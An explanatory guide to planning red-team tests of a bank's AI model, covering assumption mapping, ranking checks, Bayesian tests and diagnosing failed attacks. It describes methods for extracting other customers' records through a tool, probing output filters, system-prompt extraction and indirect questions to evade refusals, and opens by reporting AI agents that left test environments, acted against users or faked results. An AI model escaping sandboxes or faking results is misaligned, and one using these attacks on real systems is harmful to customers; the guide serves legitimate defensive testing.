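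Such incidents are no longer rare. Tom's Guide reports that by late September, OpenAI had notified more than 100 organisations that its models might have affected their systems. METR has documented 44 incidents, not all involving outside systems, in which agents from major developers acted against users' intentions, left test environments or faked results, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

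### More precise entries for the test environment

The bank's assistant answers questions and looks up accounts, so it is much less likely than a hacking agent to attack another company. But the red team might use a more capable AI agent to generate its attacks, and that agent needs limits too. The team can replace A1 with several narrower entries that a bank engineer or team member can check without attacking anything.

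| Entry | Check | Suggested by |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the test copy can connect directly to live records or the internet | An engineer tries to connect to the live database and to several outside addresses | Anthropic, Meta |
| No service that the test copy uses offers an indirect route | An engineer lists each service and everything it can connect to | OpenAI |
| No made-up customer or company has the same details as a real one | A team member compares the test data with bank records and public web addresses | Opus 4.7's target |
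| Every task given to an attacking agent is possible within its limits | A person completes a sample task by an allowed route | ExploitGym, Trajectory Labs |
| Someone will respond to an alert and has the authority to stop the test | The team triggers a harmless alert and times the response | OpenAI's June alert |

The second check can find only the connections that engineers know about, but OpenAI's agents used flaws that nobody had discovered. The last entry matters because the team can't rule out such flaws in advance. If the harmless alert goes unanswered for an hour, the team knows that an attacking agent could run for at least that long before anyone stopped it.

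## Ranking the assumptions

The bank team left two fields of its register blank: the probability that each assumption is true and the cost of checking it. The team needs both to decide what to check first. Ladino's grid uses two quick ratings instead. That suits a 20-minute exercise, but the grid can put assumptions in the wrong order, and its most serious errors involve beliefs that nobody on the team doubts.

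### The grid's four cells

The importance and uncertainty ratings in *Assumption Mapping* lead to four different instructions.

- **Test first** is for important guesses. A2, that the account tool accepts a customer number typed in the chat, belongs here because the main attack depends on it and the team has no idea whether it is true.
- **Test later** is for important assumptions that the team feels sure of. A5, that the assistant can call the tool more than once, might go here if every similar assistant the testers have seen could do so.
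- **Monitor** is for guesses that matter little, such as whether the assistant replies as quickly at noon as at midnight.
- **Ignore** is for confident beliefs that matter little, such as that the assistant's replies never contain pictures.

The team plans tests only for assumptions in the first cell, so the grid determines which assumptions get tested as well as which come first.

### How Ladino's own examples use the grid

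In two sample tables, Ladino rates 16 assumptions as high, medium or low in both importance and uncertainty. Seven of the nine possible combinations appear.

| Importance | Uncertainty | Number of assumptions | Cell |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 6 | Test first |
| High | Medium | 3 | Test later |
| Medium | High | 2 | Monitor |
| Medium | Medium | 2 | Test later |
| Medium | Low | 1 | Ignore |
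| Low | High | 1 | Monitor |
| Low | Low | 1 | Ignore |

A two-by-two grid has no place for "medium", so the person filling it in has to count medium as high or low. Ladino always counts medium uncertainty as low. Medium importance counts as high when uncertainty is medium and as low otherwise, so no single cut-off produces these placements.

An assumption of medium importance and medium uncertainty goes to "Test later". Strangely, if the team then becomes less sure of it, the assumption moves to "Monitor", and the team no longer plans to test it.

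The choice of cut-off changes the category of some real entries. Two assumptions have medium importance and high uncertainty. One is that languages other than English have the same safety training, which is close to the bank's A8, and the other is that the chatbot doesn't log or flag suspicious questions. Both would move to "Test first" if medium importance always counted as high. If it always counted as low, two assumptions about whether users can see the system prompt would drop from "Test later" to "Ignore". A team can avoid the problem by allowing only high and low ratings, or by agreeing what medium means before rating anything.

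The grid also doesn't rank assumptions within a cell, so a team with time for only one check can't use it to choose among the assumptions in "Test first". Each of Ladino's tables has three assumptions in that cell. One table takes them in the order they appear on the list, while the other moves the third ahead of the second with no explanation.

### Cox's criticism of risk matrices

Safety and security managers have used similar grids, called risk matrices, for decades. They rate each danger by how often it might happen and how bad it would be, then give it a priority such as high, medium or low. *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (Eight to Late, 2009) explains that many people believe these priorities reflect an underlying order that they could have calculated with numbers.

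In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) showed mathematically that risk matrices often don't rank risks correctly. A typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction (for example, less than 10 per cent) of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. It can give very different risks the same rating, and it can rate a smaller risk above a larger one. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reworks one of Cox's examples, in which a matrix from an American military standard puts two environmental hazards in the wrong order.

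The same reversal can happen on an assumption grid. Suppose a team counts an assumption as important if its failure would waste at least ten hours, and as uncertain if it has at least a 30 per cent chance of being false. An assumption that has a 30 per cent chance of being false and would waste 11 hours if it failed goes to "Test first", with an average loss of 3.3 hours. Another that has a 25 per cent chance of being false and would waste 40 hours goes to "Test later", although its average loss is ten hours.

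Cox found that risk matrices are "worse than useless" for some sets of risks in which the frequent ones tend to be mild and the rare ones severe, meaning that a manager who followed the matrix would do worse than one who chose at random. Something similar could easily happen in red-teaming. People tend to build plans around things they feel sure of, so the assumptions that matter most would often have the lowest uncertainty ratings.

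Two more of Cox's objections apply to assumption mapping. Different users can give the same risk opposite ratings, because they have to interpret words such as "severe" for themselves. The categories are also a poor basis for deciding how to spend money, partly because a matrix omits the cost of each remedy. Ladino's grid also omits the cost of a check.

In *What's right with risk matrices?*, Talbot (2017) defends the tool as someone who uses it in workshops. He accepts Cox's points but argues that most flaws arise only when people use a matrix alone, which he says is rare. He thinks a matrix should start a discussion and show roughly which risks deserve attention, and that managers should decide how to spend money. In his view, it hardly matters whether a top-ten risk is third or fourth. In a later reply, he adds that critics test poorly defined matrices separately from the information people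 normally put into them.

Talbot thinks the remedy is careful definition, because independent teams will probably reach similar rankings if they share a precise statement of the risk and the same descriptions of each rating. This is plausible, and it supports the earlier advice to word each assumption as a single claim. But Talbot offers no trial in which teams did reach similar rankings, and Cox had already noted that little research tests whether matrices improve decisions. Careful definitions also can't fix the reversal in the example above, where the cut-offs were already clear.

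One of Talbot's examples supports Cox on costs. A leaking pipe in an office kitchen might cause a minor injury. The assessors rate the risk "very low", then raise it to "low" after finding more than seven such incidents in ten years of records. The risk would still be near the bottom of any list, but Talbot points out that calling a plumber probably costs very little. A red team that postponed a one-hour check because the assumption had only a modest rating would make the same mistake as an office that left the leak unfixed because the risk was rated low.

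Cox and Talbot disagree less than their titles suggest. Cox recommends using matrices with caution and explaining the judgements behind them, and Talbot would agree. A red team can reasonably use the grid to cut a long list of assumptions to a handful, as long as nobody treats the ranking as a calculation.

### Important beliefs that nobody doubts

The grid has a more serious fault, which perfect cut-offs would not fix. If the team is confident about an important belief but wrong, the grid puts that belief in "Test later".

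In Ladino's tables, none of the 16 assumptions combines high importance with low uncertainty. The cell for important assumptions that the team is confident about has five entries, but all of them have medium uncertainty. The tables are only illustrations, but a real list could easily have the same gap, because people rarely write down what they consider obvious. The assumptions most likely to cause a nasty surprise may therefore be missing from the grid.

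Under Ladino's grid, the assumptions in this cell can wait. Under Mason, Mitroff and Emshoff's older grid, they are the ones that rival groups challenge, according to the Institute for Manufacturing's description of the method.

Rating assumptions by evidence, as Bland does, catches some confident mistakes. The bank team could do this using the "ground" field in its register. A tester may be 95 per cent sure that no separate filter removes account data from answers (A3), but the ground is still a guess if nobody has observed anything about this bank.

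Evidence isn't a complete substitute for probability. A team may have no evidence for a belief that is almost certainly true, such as that the test copy will accept messages containing commas, and a team that checked every such belief would never finish. A team may also have misleading evidence for a false belief. Before the incidents of 2026, Anthropic believed its test environments were sealed because of a misunderstanding with the firm that built them, so a field marked "developer's statement" would have been filled in.

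A sensible compromise is to rate an assumption as low in uncertainty only if somebody has observed it on this target or found it in a document that describes the current version. Even a confident guess counts as uncertain. The team can then estimate probabilities for the important assumptions and use those estimates to decide the order.

### Three kinds of loss

Ladino's test of importance asks only whether the attack would fail. That covers just three of the bank team's eight assumptions.

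| What happens if the assumption is false | Assumptions | When the team is likely to find out |
|---|---|---|
| The plan fails | A2, A3, A5 | During the engagement |
| The report is wrong about the live service | A4, A6, A7, A8 | After the report, or never |
| People outside the test get hurt | A1 | When someone complains or investigates |

If A2 is false, the team loses some time, but the attack itself exposes the mistake.

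If A7 is false, the tester may get a made-up customer's balance and report it to the bank, which then discovers that the live service has a filter the test copy lacked. It would be worse if the test copy had the extra filter, because the team would report that the attack failed and the bank would leave real customers exposed.

The team can still estimate this second kind of loss in hours. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that the test copy differs in a way that matters, and that repeating the affected tests would take 16 hours. The expected loss is 4.8 hours, so a two-hour comparison of configuration files is easily worthwhile. The team should make the comparison before running any tests that it might have to repeat. The case for checking is even stronger because this estimate leaves out the harm to customers if nobody ever notices the difference.

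The team should not rank a precondition such as A1, because outsiders could be harmed if it is false. Suppose everyone is 98 per cent sure that the test copy is sealed, and a proper check would take eight hours. Any method that compares the chance of a mistake with the effort of finding it would put this check near the bottom of the list, after the attacks that could expose real customers.

Making the check a condition of starting is simpler and fairer than fixing the arithmetic by giving such harm an enormous number. To choose that number, someone would have to decide how many hours of a tester's time equal a stranger's bank records, and the stranger would have no say. If nobody can confirm A1, the bank has to provide a test copy that the team can verify, or the engagement doesn't begin.

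### An order for assumptions that a plan needs

The attack on the account tool works only if A2, A3 and A5 are all true. If any is false, the team will drop this plan and choose another. The team therefore doesn't need to rate their importance separately, but it still has to decide which to check first.

Suppose it makes these estimates:

| Assumption | Chance of being false | Check | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
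| A2: the tool accepts a typed customer number | 0.5 | Read the tool's code, because its developer is away | 5 hours |
| A3: no filter removes account data from answers | 0.3 | Go through the settings with a bank engineer | 6 hours |
| A5: the assistant can call the tool more than once | 0.2 | Ask the engineers about limits, then ask an ordinary question that needs two lookups | 1 hour |

If all three assumptions are true, the checks take 12 hours in any order. The order matters because the team stops as soon as it finds a false assumption, and a good order tends to reach that point in fewer hours.

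The team should divide each assumption's chance of being false by the hours needed to check it, then start with the highest result. A5 scores 0.2 per hour, A2 scores 0.1 and A3 scores 0.05, so the team should start with A5, even though they doubt it least.

To see why the rule works, imagine any order and look at two neighbouring checks, *i* and *j*. Let *f* be the chance that an assumption is false and *c* the cost of checking it. Once the team reaches this pair, it always pays for the first check, and it pays for the second only if the first assumption is true. The average costs are:

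- *i* before *j*: cᵢ + (1 − fᵢ)cⱼ
- *j* before *i*: cⱼ + (1 − fⱼ)cᵢ

Subtracting the second line from the first leaves fⱼcᵢ − fᵢcⱼ, so checking *i* first is cheaper whenever fᵢ/cᵢ is greater than fⱼ/cⱼ. Swapping the pair doesn't affect the earlier checks, which have already happened, or the later ones, which the team reaches only if both assumptions are true. Any order that breaks the rule has at least one neighbouring pair the wrong way round, and swapping that pair makes the order cheaper. The team can keep swapping until every pair follows the rule, and no other order will be cheaper on average.

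For example, checking A2 and then A5 costs 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 hours on average. Checking A5 first costs 1 + 0.8 × 5 = 5 hours. Including A3 gives these totals:

| Order | How the team might arrive at it | Calculation | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A5, A2, A3 | The rule | 1 + 0.8 × 5 + 0.8 × 0.5 × 6 | 7.4 hours |
| A2, A3, A5 | Most uncertain first | 5 + 0.5 × 6 + 0.5 × 0.7 × 1 | 8.35 hours |
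| A3, A2, A5 | Most expensive first | 6 + 0.7 × 5 + 0.7 × 0.5 × 1 | 9.85 hours |

The last order is the worst of the six possible ones. Ranking by uncertainty alone takes about an hour longer than following the rule, because the team spends five hours on A2 before trying a one-hour check.

The rule comes from research on testing machinery. Hakansson (1967), in *An Adaptive Method of Test Selection in System Development*, a RAND study for the US Air Force, credits Johnson with first working out which part of a failed system to test first. *Time-critical testing and search problems* (Agnetis, Hermans and colleagues, 2021) dates that work to 1956. In 1959, Price asked how a factory inspector should order a series of tests when an item is rejected as soon as it fails one. His solution was to compare every possible order, according to Grieshop (1972) in *An Analysis of the System Effectiveness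 of a Sequential Manpower Training Model*. This is easy with three tests but not with eight, which can be ordered in 40,320 ways.

Mitten then found the simple rule. According to Agnetis and colleagues, he and Boothroyd discovered it independently in 1960, as did Kadane in 1969. *Sequential testing problem* (Ünlüyurt, 2025) cites a 1972 paper by Butterworth instead, but Mitten's and Boothroyd's work is earlier.

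### Where the rule stops working

The proof applies when the checks always give the right answer, each takes the same effort whenever the team does it, and the assumptions are independent. Assumptions about guardrails are often not independent. If the team finds a filter on the assistant's answers, it should probably also become less confident that refusals come from the model. Ünlüyurt reports that finding the best order is computationally hard in general when results depend on one another, although a known method never requires more than four times the effort of the best order. This hardly matters for a list of three or four assumptions, because the team can compare all the orders or choose the next check after each result.

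Some checks also have to wait for others. A tester can't ask the assistant to make two lookups until someone has confirmed A1. Kadane and Simon extended the rule to such cases in *Optimal Detection Search*. They group a check with the ones that must come before it, and compare groups by what they achieve for the total effort. An easy but unpromising check can then deserve an early place because a very informative one depends on it.

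The team could finish all three bank checks within six hours by giving each to a different person. But Agnetis and colleagues prove that a tight deadline is the only good reason to do this, because one early failure could make the other testers' work unnecessary. If the team has until Friday, one person can check A5 while the others work on something else.

The rule reverses when any one of several plans would be enough. Suppose the team has three separate ways to obtain another customer's records and needs only one to work. It should divide each plan's chance of success by the effort needed to check it, and again start with the highest result. In both cases, the aim is to settle the question with the least effort.

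### What a check is worth

Some checks take more work than their results could justify. The ordering rule doesn't identify them, because it presupposes that the team should check something. The team has to consider what it would do differently with the result of each check to find them.

Suppose the bank team can choose between two plans. Plan X is to attack the account tool, which is worth ten points if A2 is true and nothing if it is false. Plan Y is to look for weaknesses elsewhere, which is worth four points either way. For simplicity, assume A2 is the only thing in doubt. If A2 is true with probability *p*, Plan X is worth 10*p* points on average, so without more information the team should choose X when *p* is above 0.4 and Y when it is below.

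Now suppose the team could learn for certain whether A2 is true. The team would choose X if A2 is true and Y if it is false, which gives an average of 10*p* + 4(1 − *p*). The value of perfect information is this average minus the average for whichever plan is better without the information.

| Probability that A2 is true | Best plan without the answer | Average with the answer | Value of the answer |
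|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Y, worth 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 0.4 | X or Y, worth 4 | 6.4 | 2.4 |
| 0.5 | X, worth 5 | 7.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.6 | X, worth 6 | 7.6 | 1.6 |
| 0.95 | X, worth 9.5 | 9.7 | 0.2 |

The value is highest at 0.4, where the two plans are equally good. *The Value of Information and Intensity of Preference* showed that, under quite general conditions, information is worth most to someone who is indifferent between the options. Bickel, in *Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information*, attributes an earlier version of this result to Mehrez and Stulman (1982).

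The most uncertain assumption is not always the best one to check. If Plan Y were worth eight points instead of four, the choice between the plans would be closest for a team that was 80 per cent sure of A2. Checking A2 would then be worth 1.6 points to that team, but only one point to a team that thought A2 was as likely true as false. The 80 per cent belief would probably fall under "Test later" on Ladino's grid, because the grid is based only on how unsure the team is, not on how good its second-best plan is.

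Checking an assumption has no value unless the answer could change the plan. If Plan Y were worth zero, the team would attack the account tool whatever it believed about A2, so it would gain nothing from checking first. The same applies if the bank's contract requires the attack. Small changes in belief are often worthless for the same reason. *Payoffs-Beliefs Duality and the Value of Information* (2019) notes that when there are only a few options, a slight change in belief doesn't change the best choice unless the person was already indifferent. A check that could only lower the team's confidence in A2 from 95 to 90 per cent would leave Plan X well ahead.

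The team also has to subtract the value of the time a check takes. If it values an hour at 0.3 points, the five hours needed to check A2 are worth 1.5 points. At a probability of 0.5, the answer is worth two points, so the check has a net gain of 0.5 points. At 0.6 it is barely worth doing, and at 0.95 it would waste time. Real checks are worth less than these figures because they sometimes give the wrong answer. The value of perfect information is therefore most useful as an upper limit. If the time a check takes is worth more than this, the check can't be worth running.

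The calculation does not protect against overconfidence. A team that is 95 per cent sure of A2 would value the check at 0.2 points. If a fairer estimate were 60 per cent, the check would be worth 1.6 points, eight times as much. This is the same mistake as putting an important belief in "Test later", and a formula can make it look more respectable. The team should examine the grounds for an assumption before it trusts the probability.

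Looking at one assumption at a time can also mislead. Suppose Plan X needs two independent assumptions, each with a 30 per cent chance of being true. Confirming one of them would raise the plan's average value from 0.9 points to 3, still less than Plan Y's 4. Neither check alone would change the decision, so each appears worthless. But there is a 9 per cent chance that both assumptions are true, and the team would then gain 6 points by switching to Plan X. Together, the two checks are therefore worth up to 0.54 points.

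### When rough ratings are enough

A red team's choice of what to check first already implies a probability estimate, even if some members object that they have no data to base one on. Hakansson answers the same objection about new weapons, for which there is by definition no directly applicable experience. He cites McKean's observation that anyone who takes a position on an uncertain question implicitly puts numbers on things they refuse to quantify openly. For example, a team that spends its first morning on A2 has already decided that the check is worth a morning. If the team writes down "0.5 and five hours", a colleague can disagree with a specific number.

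The estimates don't need to be very accurate. In the bank example, each assumption scores twice as much as the next, so any single estimate could be wrong by almost a factor of two without changing the order. If checking A2 took three hours instead of five, A5 would still come first, but if it took two, A2 should overtake it. Even swapping a pair would do little damage. With the original estimates, checking A2 before A5 would raise the average total from 7.4 hours to 7.9.

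An experiment with motorcycle mechanics in the 1980s points to the same conclusion. Kalagnanam and Henrion (2013), in *A Comparison of Decision Analysis and Expert Rules for Sequential Diagnosis*, asked experienced mechanics in what order they would test the parts that might explain a fault, how likely each part was to be the cause, and how long each would take to test. They then used the ratio rule to calculate a better order from the mechanics' own estimates.

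The rule's order was 14 per cent faster on average across two mechanics and five kinds of fault. It saved the most time on an engine that idled badly, cutting the average from 50 minutes to 32. One mechanic had tested a blocked jet before looking for an air leak, although the leak was five times as likely and took half as long to find. The rule's order generally stayed faster until the estimates were wrong by a factor of about 2.5. The savings are calculated, since nobody timed real repairs in both orders. The mechanics may also have had aims other than speed. One accepted that the new order was better, while the other preferred to follow the chain of causes through the engine.

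Their estimates also suggest which numbers a red team should question most. The two mechanics' time estimates differed by up to a factor of three, but the mechanics agreed on which tests were quick and which were slow. They disagreed even about which faults were most common, perhaps because mechanics at dealerships saw new motorcycles and those in garages saw older ones. Red-teamers have the same problem if one has spent a year on bank assistants and another has tested programming tools. They can probably agree that reading code takes longer than sending an email, but their probability estimates will reflect the systems each has seen.

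It may help to ask for a frequency, which Talbot recommends because many educated people misread percentages but understand counts. Instead of asking how uncertain A3 is, the team can ask, "Out of ten banks like this one, how many would have a filter on the answers?" A tester who has seen only three banks will then realise how little evidence supports the estimate. If the team still can't agree, it can try the lowest and highest estimates and see whether the order changes. *Distributionally Robust k-of-n Sequential Testing* (2026) develops a formal version of this approach, which judges each order by its worst-case average cost and finds an order whose cost is at most twice the lowest possible.

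For most short engagements, high and low ratings are enough if the checks take roughly the same time and the team can finish all the important ones. Putting twelve half-hour checks in the perfect order would save little time, and discussing the order could easily take longer than doing one check too early. Numerical estimates become worthwhile when one check takes an hour and another takes a day, or when the team is considering skipping a check. Even then, only the handful of assumptions that could change the plan need them, and making the estimates for each should take a few minutes.

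## From reconnaissance to active probing

The bank team has to update its register throughout the engagement, because each answer can change the ranking. If A2 turns out to be false, for example, the team drops its main plan, and A3 and A5 matter much less. The team should also learn as much as it can from questions, documents and ordinary use before it sends anything designed to make the assistant fail.

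### From scoping to the final report

The table shows which entries the team adds to the register and which it closes at each of ten stages. The team marks an entry closed once it is settled or no longer needed, but keeps the line because it may have to reopen the entry if the assistant changes later.

| Stage | What enters | What leaves |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Beliefs about who owns each part of the target and who has agreed to the test | Beliefs about anything the scope excludes |
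| 2. Questions to the owner | The owner's answers, marked "developer's statement" | Guesses that the answers replace |
| 3. Document review | Details from designs and settings, and any conflict with the owner's answers | Guesses that a current document settles |
| 4. First map | Everything else the plan relies on, with ratings | Duplicates, and beliefs that would change nothing if false |
| 5. Preconditions | Evidence that the test copy is sealed | A1, once someone has confirmed it |
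| 6. Cheap checks | Observations and revised probabilities | Entries that the checks settle |
| 7. New ranking | Assumptions behind any replacement plan | Entries that only the abandoned plan needed |
| 8. Active probing | Results, with the number of attempts | Every assumption that a successful attack proves true |
| 9. Diagnosis of failures | Assumptions that nobody had listed | The false assumption behind each failure |
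| 10. Report | The limits that open entries place on each conclusion | Nothing, because open entries go into the report |

Scoping can add a second precondition to the bank's list. The Penetration Testing Execution Standard warns that customers cannot give permission on behalf of the companies that host their systems. The bank rents its model, so the team needs to add the entry "The model's supplier has agreed to this test." If the supplier has not agreed, an attack on a shared service could affect its other customers.

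The wording of a question affects how useful the owner's answer is. One of the standard's questions for system administrators is when they last restored their backups. This is better than asking whether the backups work, because an administrator can answer "yes" to that without having restored one. The bank team could similarly ask when somebody last saw a filter remove account data from an answer. If nobody can remember a case, the team has learned something about A3, though the filter may exist and have had nothing to remove.

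Reading documents after the first conversation helps the team notice contradictions. Suppose the project manager says there is no output filter, but a diagram shows an unlabelled component between the model and the customer. The team should record both and leave A3 open, because the diagram could be out of date, or the manager might not know about a component that another department installed.

Easy checks come before active probing because an attack is often a poor way to answer a simple question. In the worked example in *Assumption Mapping*, the tester wants to know whether the system prompt restricts certain information, and attacks the chatbot to make it reveal the prompt. The attack recovers only fragments, when the chatbot's owner could have emailed the whole prompt. An attack makes sense if the team wants to know whether an outsider could read the prompt, but that tests a guardrail,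 which the team should record as a separate entry.

By the eighth stage, one successful attempt can close several entries, but a failure is much harder to interpret. If the tester obtains a second made-up customer's balance through the account tool, A2, A3 and A5 were all true for that attempt.

### When to repeat the exercise

*Assumption Mapping* gives four occasions for the exercise, and each has a different purpose:

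- **Before a new engagement**, the team maps its beliefs about the target. This is the fourth stage in the table.
- **Between reconnaissance and active testing**, it decides what to probe first, using what it has learned. This is the seventh stage.
- **When an attack isn't working**, it looks for beliefs that it never wrote down.
- **After a failed attack**, it works out which belief was wrong.

A change to the target should be a fifth occasion, because it can make a correct entry false without any attack having failed.

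Oddly, the kickoff agenda on the same site doesn't include the exercise. *Workshop* describes a meeting of three hours and 55 minutes in which four to eight people study the target, invent an attacker to imitate, think of attacks, and plan the best one or two in detail. The 90-minute, full-day and multi-day versions also omit the exercise.

The part closest to assumption mapping is a ten-minute inventory of defences, in which participants list the filters, rate limits, moderation and logging they know about. They have to be specific, for example by naming the words a filter blocks rather than writing "Has content filtering". A team can test these entries, but nobody has to explain how they know a defence exists.

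Under the agenda, participants discuss what the builders assumed about users, and later what their imaginary attacker assumes, but they never list their own assumptions. They then vote for the attacks that seem most likely to succeed, most valuable to test or most interesting. The bank team could easily choose the attack on the account tool without anyone having asked whether the tool accepts a typed customer number.

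Assumption mapping would fit best just after the vote, during the 45 minutes for planning the winning attack. The agenda already gives ten of those minutes to what has to happen before each step. The team could spend another ten asking which of those things it has confirmed.

### The same work in three published guides

Published guides include much of this work under other names. The table compares planning in the *GenAI Red Teaming Guide* (2025), from the software security non-profit OWASP, with planning in the standard for ordinary penetration tests and the Japanese guide.

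| Job | Penetration Testing Execution Standard | OWASP | Japan AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make sure the team may attack the target | Confirm that the customer owns every address, and ask outside hosts for permission | Agree the scope and obtain permission from stakeholders | Find out who supplies each component, and follow the suppliers' terms of use |
| Learn about the target | Send questionnaires to managers and administrators | Study the model's structure and take the application apart on paper | Collect diagrams, system prompts, rate limits and details of existing defences |
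| Choose what to attack | Set goals tied to the customer's business | Build a threat model, then attack scenarios | Write risk scenarios, then attack scenarios |
| Prepare for trouble | List contacts who are available at any hour | Set emergency and escalation procedures | Agree whom to alert, and when to stop the test |
| Test again | Within a fixed period after the final report | After repairs, with a second report | After repairs, and after later changes to the system |

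The standard's meeting "to validate assumptions" sounds the most like assumption mapping, but it mostly covers permission, including who owns the equipment and which countries' laws apply. A separate questionnaire is closer to A3 because it has questions about firewalls and other devices that might affect the results, but it does not cover language models.

OWASP covers them in detail, but not all of it would help the bank team. For example, its reconnaissance stage includes finding out how many layers the model has, which has no bearing on where the account tool gets its customer number. A more useful step is to check whether a weakness found in the model alone also appears in the complete system. A filter or a limited tool could make the weakness harmless, but many red teams assume without noticing that it carries over.

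The Japan AI Safety Institute comes closest to assumption mapping. While developing risk scenarios, data scientists and security staff assess whether each proposed attack is feasible and what it would need to work. This is similar to working backwards from a plan, but the purpose is to judge how likely and how damaging the attack is, so an answer can go into the scenario without being verified.

None of these planning stages includes writing down the team's unconfirmed beliefs, the reasons for each, and how confident the team is in it. Still, a team that collected everything on the Japanese list would have far fewer unconfirmed beliefs to map. Assumption mapping is probably most useful when the system's owner withholds information or gives the team incorrect information.

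The guides also cover permission from suppliers and the conditions under which a test must stop, neither of which has a place on Ladino's form. The bank team needs both even if its map is perfect.

The two AI guides date from 2025, and neither has a newer edition. The Japan AI Safety Institute still lists version 1.10, from March 2025. That version added documents from a real exercise on a system that searches documents before answering. OWASP's *Red Teaming & Evaluation* lists newer criteria for choosing red-teaming suppliers, but no second edition of the guide. South Korea published a government guide on 7 July 2026 that defines targets in four layers, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Korea Ministry of Science and ICT and Korea Internet and Security Agency* (2026). The penetration-testing standard's page is undated.

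### Choosing a check that can tell true from false

A discriminating test is a check whose likely result depends on whether the assumption is true. The team thinks there is a 0.7 probability that A3, the assumption that no separate filter removes account data from answers, is true. Going through the settings with an engineer would settle this but take six hours. A much quicker test would be to log in as a made-up customer and ask for that customer's own balance, counting the result as a pass if the figure appears.

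The check can pass even if there is a filter, because the filter might let customers see their own balances and remove only other people's. It can also fail when there is no filter, because the model sometimes gives a vague answer. Suppose the team estimates that the check passes with probability 0.9 if there is no filter and 0.3 if there is one.

Now imagine 100 banks like this one. On the team's estimates, 70 have no filter, and 63 of those pass the check. The other 30 have a filter, and nine of those pass. So 72 banks pass, of which 63 have no filter. After one pass, the probability that A3 is true is therefore 63/72, or 0.875. This is Bayes' rule, which in symbols is:

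P(no filter | pass) = (0.7 × 0.9) / (0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3) = 0.875

A second, independent pass raises the probability to about 0.95. Other results can be worked out in the same way.

| Result | Probability that A3 is true |
|---|---|
| Before any check | 0.70 |
| One pass | 0.875 |
| Two independent passes | 0.95 |
| One failure | 0.25 |
| One pass and one failure | 0.50 |

A failure is stronger evidence for a filter than a pass is against one. Each pass multiplies the odds that A3 is true by three (0.9 ÷ 0.3), while each failure divides them by seven (0.7 ÷ 0.1).

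A check that is equally likely to pass whether an assumption is true or false provides no evidence about that assumption. For example, the tester could ask when the bank's branches open. The answer contains no account data, so a filter would not affect it. Even if the assistant answered a hundred such questions correctly, the probability of A3 should stay at 0.7.

This mistake is easy to miss when a result looks like success. One assumption in Ladino's worked example is that indirect questions might get past the chatbot's refusals. The chatbot refuses a direct question about salary bands, but when the tester asks for a summary of the company's approach to pay, it gives a general framework. Ladino records the assumption as confirmed. But a general framework may not be confidential, so a chatbot with perfect guardrails could have given the same two replies. A better check would be to place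 a made-up confidential figure in the documents and see whether it appears in the summary.

The second pass must also be independent of the first. Suppose that 30 per cent of filters always show customers their own balances and the rest never do. Asking for the balance again can't distinguish a filter that always shows it from no filter at all. After two passes, the probability of A3 would be about 0.86, slightly lower than after one, because a filter that always shows the balance passes every time, while an unfiltered assistant sometimes fails.

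The team also needs a test for filters that act on the model's output. OWASP notes that it may be more efficient to test content filters with handwritten cases than to try to get a harmful answer from the model. A bank engineer could write an answer containing two made-up customers' balances and send it through the last part of the system. If one balance disappears, there is a filter. Variation in the model's responses doesn't affect the result, because the model didn't write the answer.

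The estimates of 0.9 and 0.3 are guesses. If filters let a customer's own balance through 60 per cent of the time, one pass would raise the probability only to about 0.78. The team should write down both estimates in the register before running the check.

### How many attempts are enough

A model can answer the same request differently each time, so one refusal shows little about how often the assistant refuses. If the team repeats the request and sees no failures, it can set an upper limit on the failure rate. If the assistant gives away a record at rate *r* and the attempts are independent, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* attempts is (1 − r)ⁿ. The usual 95 per cent limit is the value of *r* that makes this chance 5 per cent, which is roughly 3/*n* when *n* is large.

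| Attempts without a failure | Highest failure rate still allowed at 95 per cent confidence |
|---|---|
| 15 | 18% |
| 30 | 10% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Thirty attempts without a failure are still compatible with a failure rate of about 10 per cent. Even at a rate of 1 per cent, someone who tried 100 times would have a better-than-even chance of getting a record.

OWASP recommends trying each attack several times, since one that fails at first may succeed later. Its guide gives the example of flagging a prompt as potentially vulnerable if it succeeds after 15 attempts. That is reasonable for recording a weakness, but a team that stops after 15 failed attempts should not report that the prompt doesn't work, because its true success rate could still be almost one in five.

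The limit applies only to what the team repeated. If a tester sends the same English sentence 300 times, the result covers only that sentence, and a slightly different one might succeed immediately. OWASP therefore recommends varying the wording as well as repeating it. The bank team could send 30 different requests ten times each, but it should also report the results for each wording, because a single one might account for every failure. Attempts are also not independent if the system remembers earlier warning signs, as OpenAI's Astra can.

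Repeating a check can't distinguish between explanations that would produce the same result. Three hundred refusals would be good evidence that the assistant usually refuses, but the team would expect them whether the model or a filter was responsible, so they wouldn't be evidence for or against A4.

### Tracing a failed attack

Suppose the bank team attacks the account tool without doing its checks first. The tester asks for the second made-up customer's balance and doesn't get it.

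When an attack fails, the team should first establish whether the failure was chance. If the attack works half the time when all the assumptions are true, one failure means little, but five independent failures in a row would happen only about 3 per cent of the time. After such a run, the team should look for a false assumption.

The failures alone don't show which assumption is false. On the estimates used for ranking, A2 has a 50 per cent chance of being false, A3 30 per cent and A5 20 per cent, so there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one is false. If repeated failure means exactly that at least one is false, the chances rise to 69 per cent for A2, 42 per cent for A3 and 28 per cent for A5. These add up to more than 100 per cent because several assumptions can be false at once.

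So A2 is probably the false assumption, but a tester who crossed it out without checking would be wrong almost a third of the time. It is better to have a bank engineer follow the request through the logs to find out how far it got.

| Last thing the logs show | Likely explanation | Entry affected |
|---|---|---|
| The message arrived, but the model never received it | A filter in front of the model stopped it | A4 is false for this request |
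| The model received it but did not call the account tool again | The model refused, or the software limits the number of calls | A5 needs a separate check |
| The tool received the second customer's number but returned the first customer's record | The tool takes the number from the login | A2 is false |
| The tool returned the second customer's record, but the answer did not contain it | A filter removed it, or the model left it out | A3 needs a separate check |

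The team has to arrange access to these logs before it starts. The Japan AI Safety Institute advises teams to decide during preparation which service will supply the logs they need, and warns that commercial suppliers may provide only limited logs. If the logs don't cover the supplier's own system, the team may never learn what happened inside the model.

Without logs, the tester can change one thing at a time. For example, if the assistant answers an ordinary question that needs two lookups, A5 is true and something else caused the failure.

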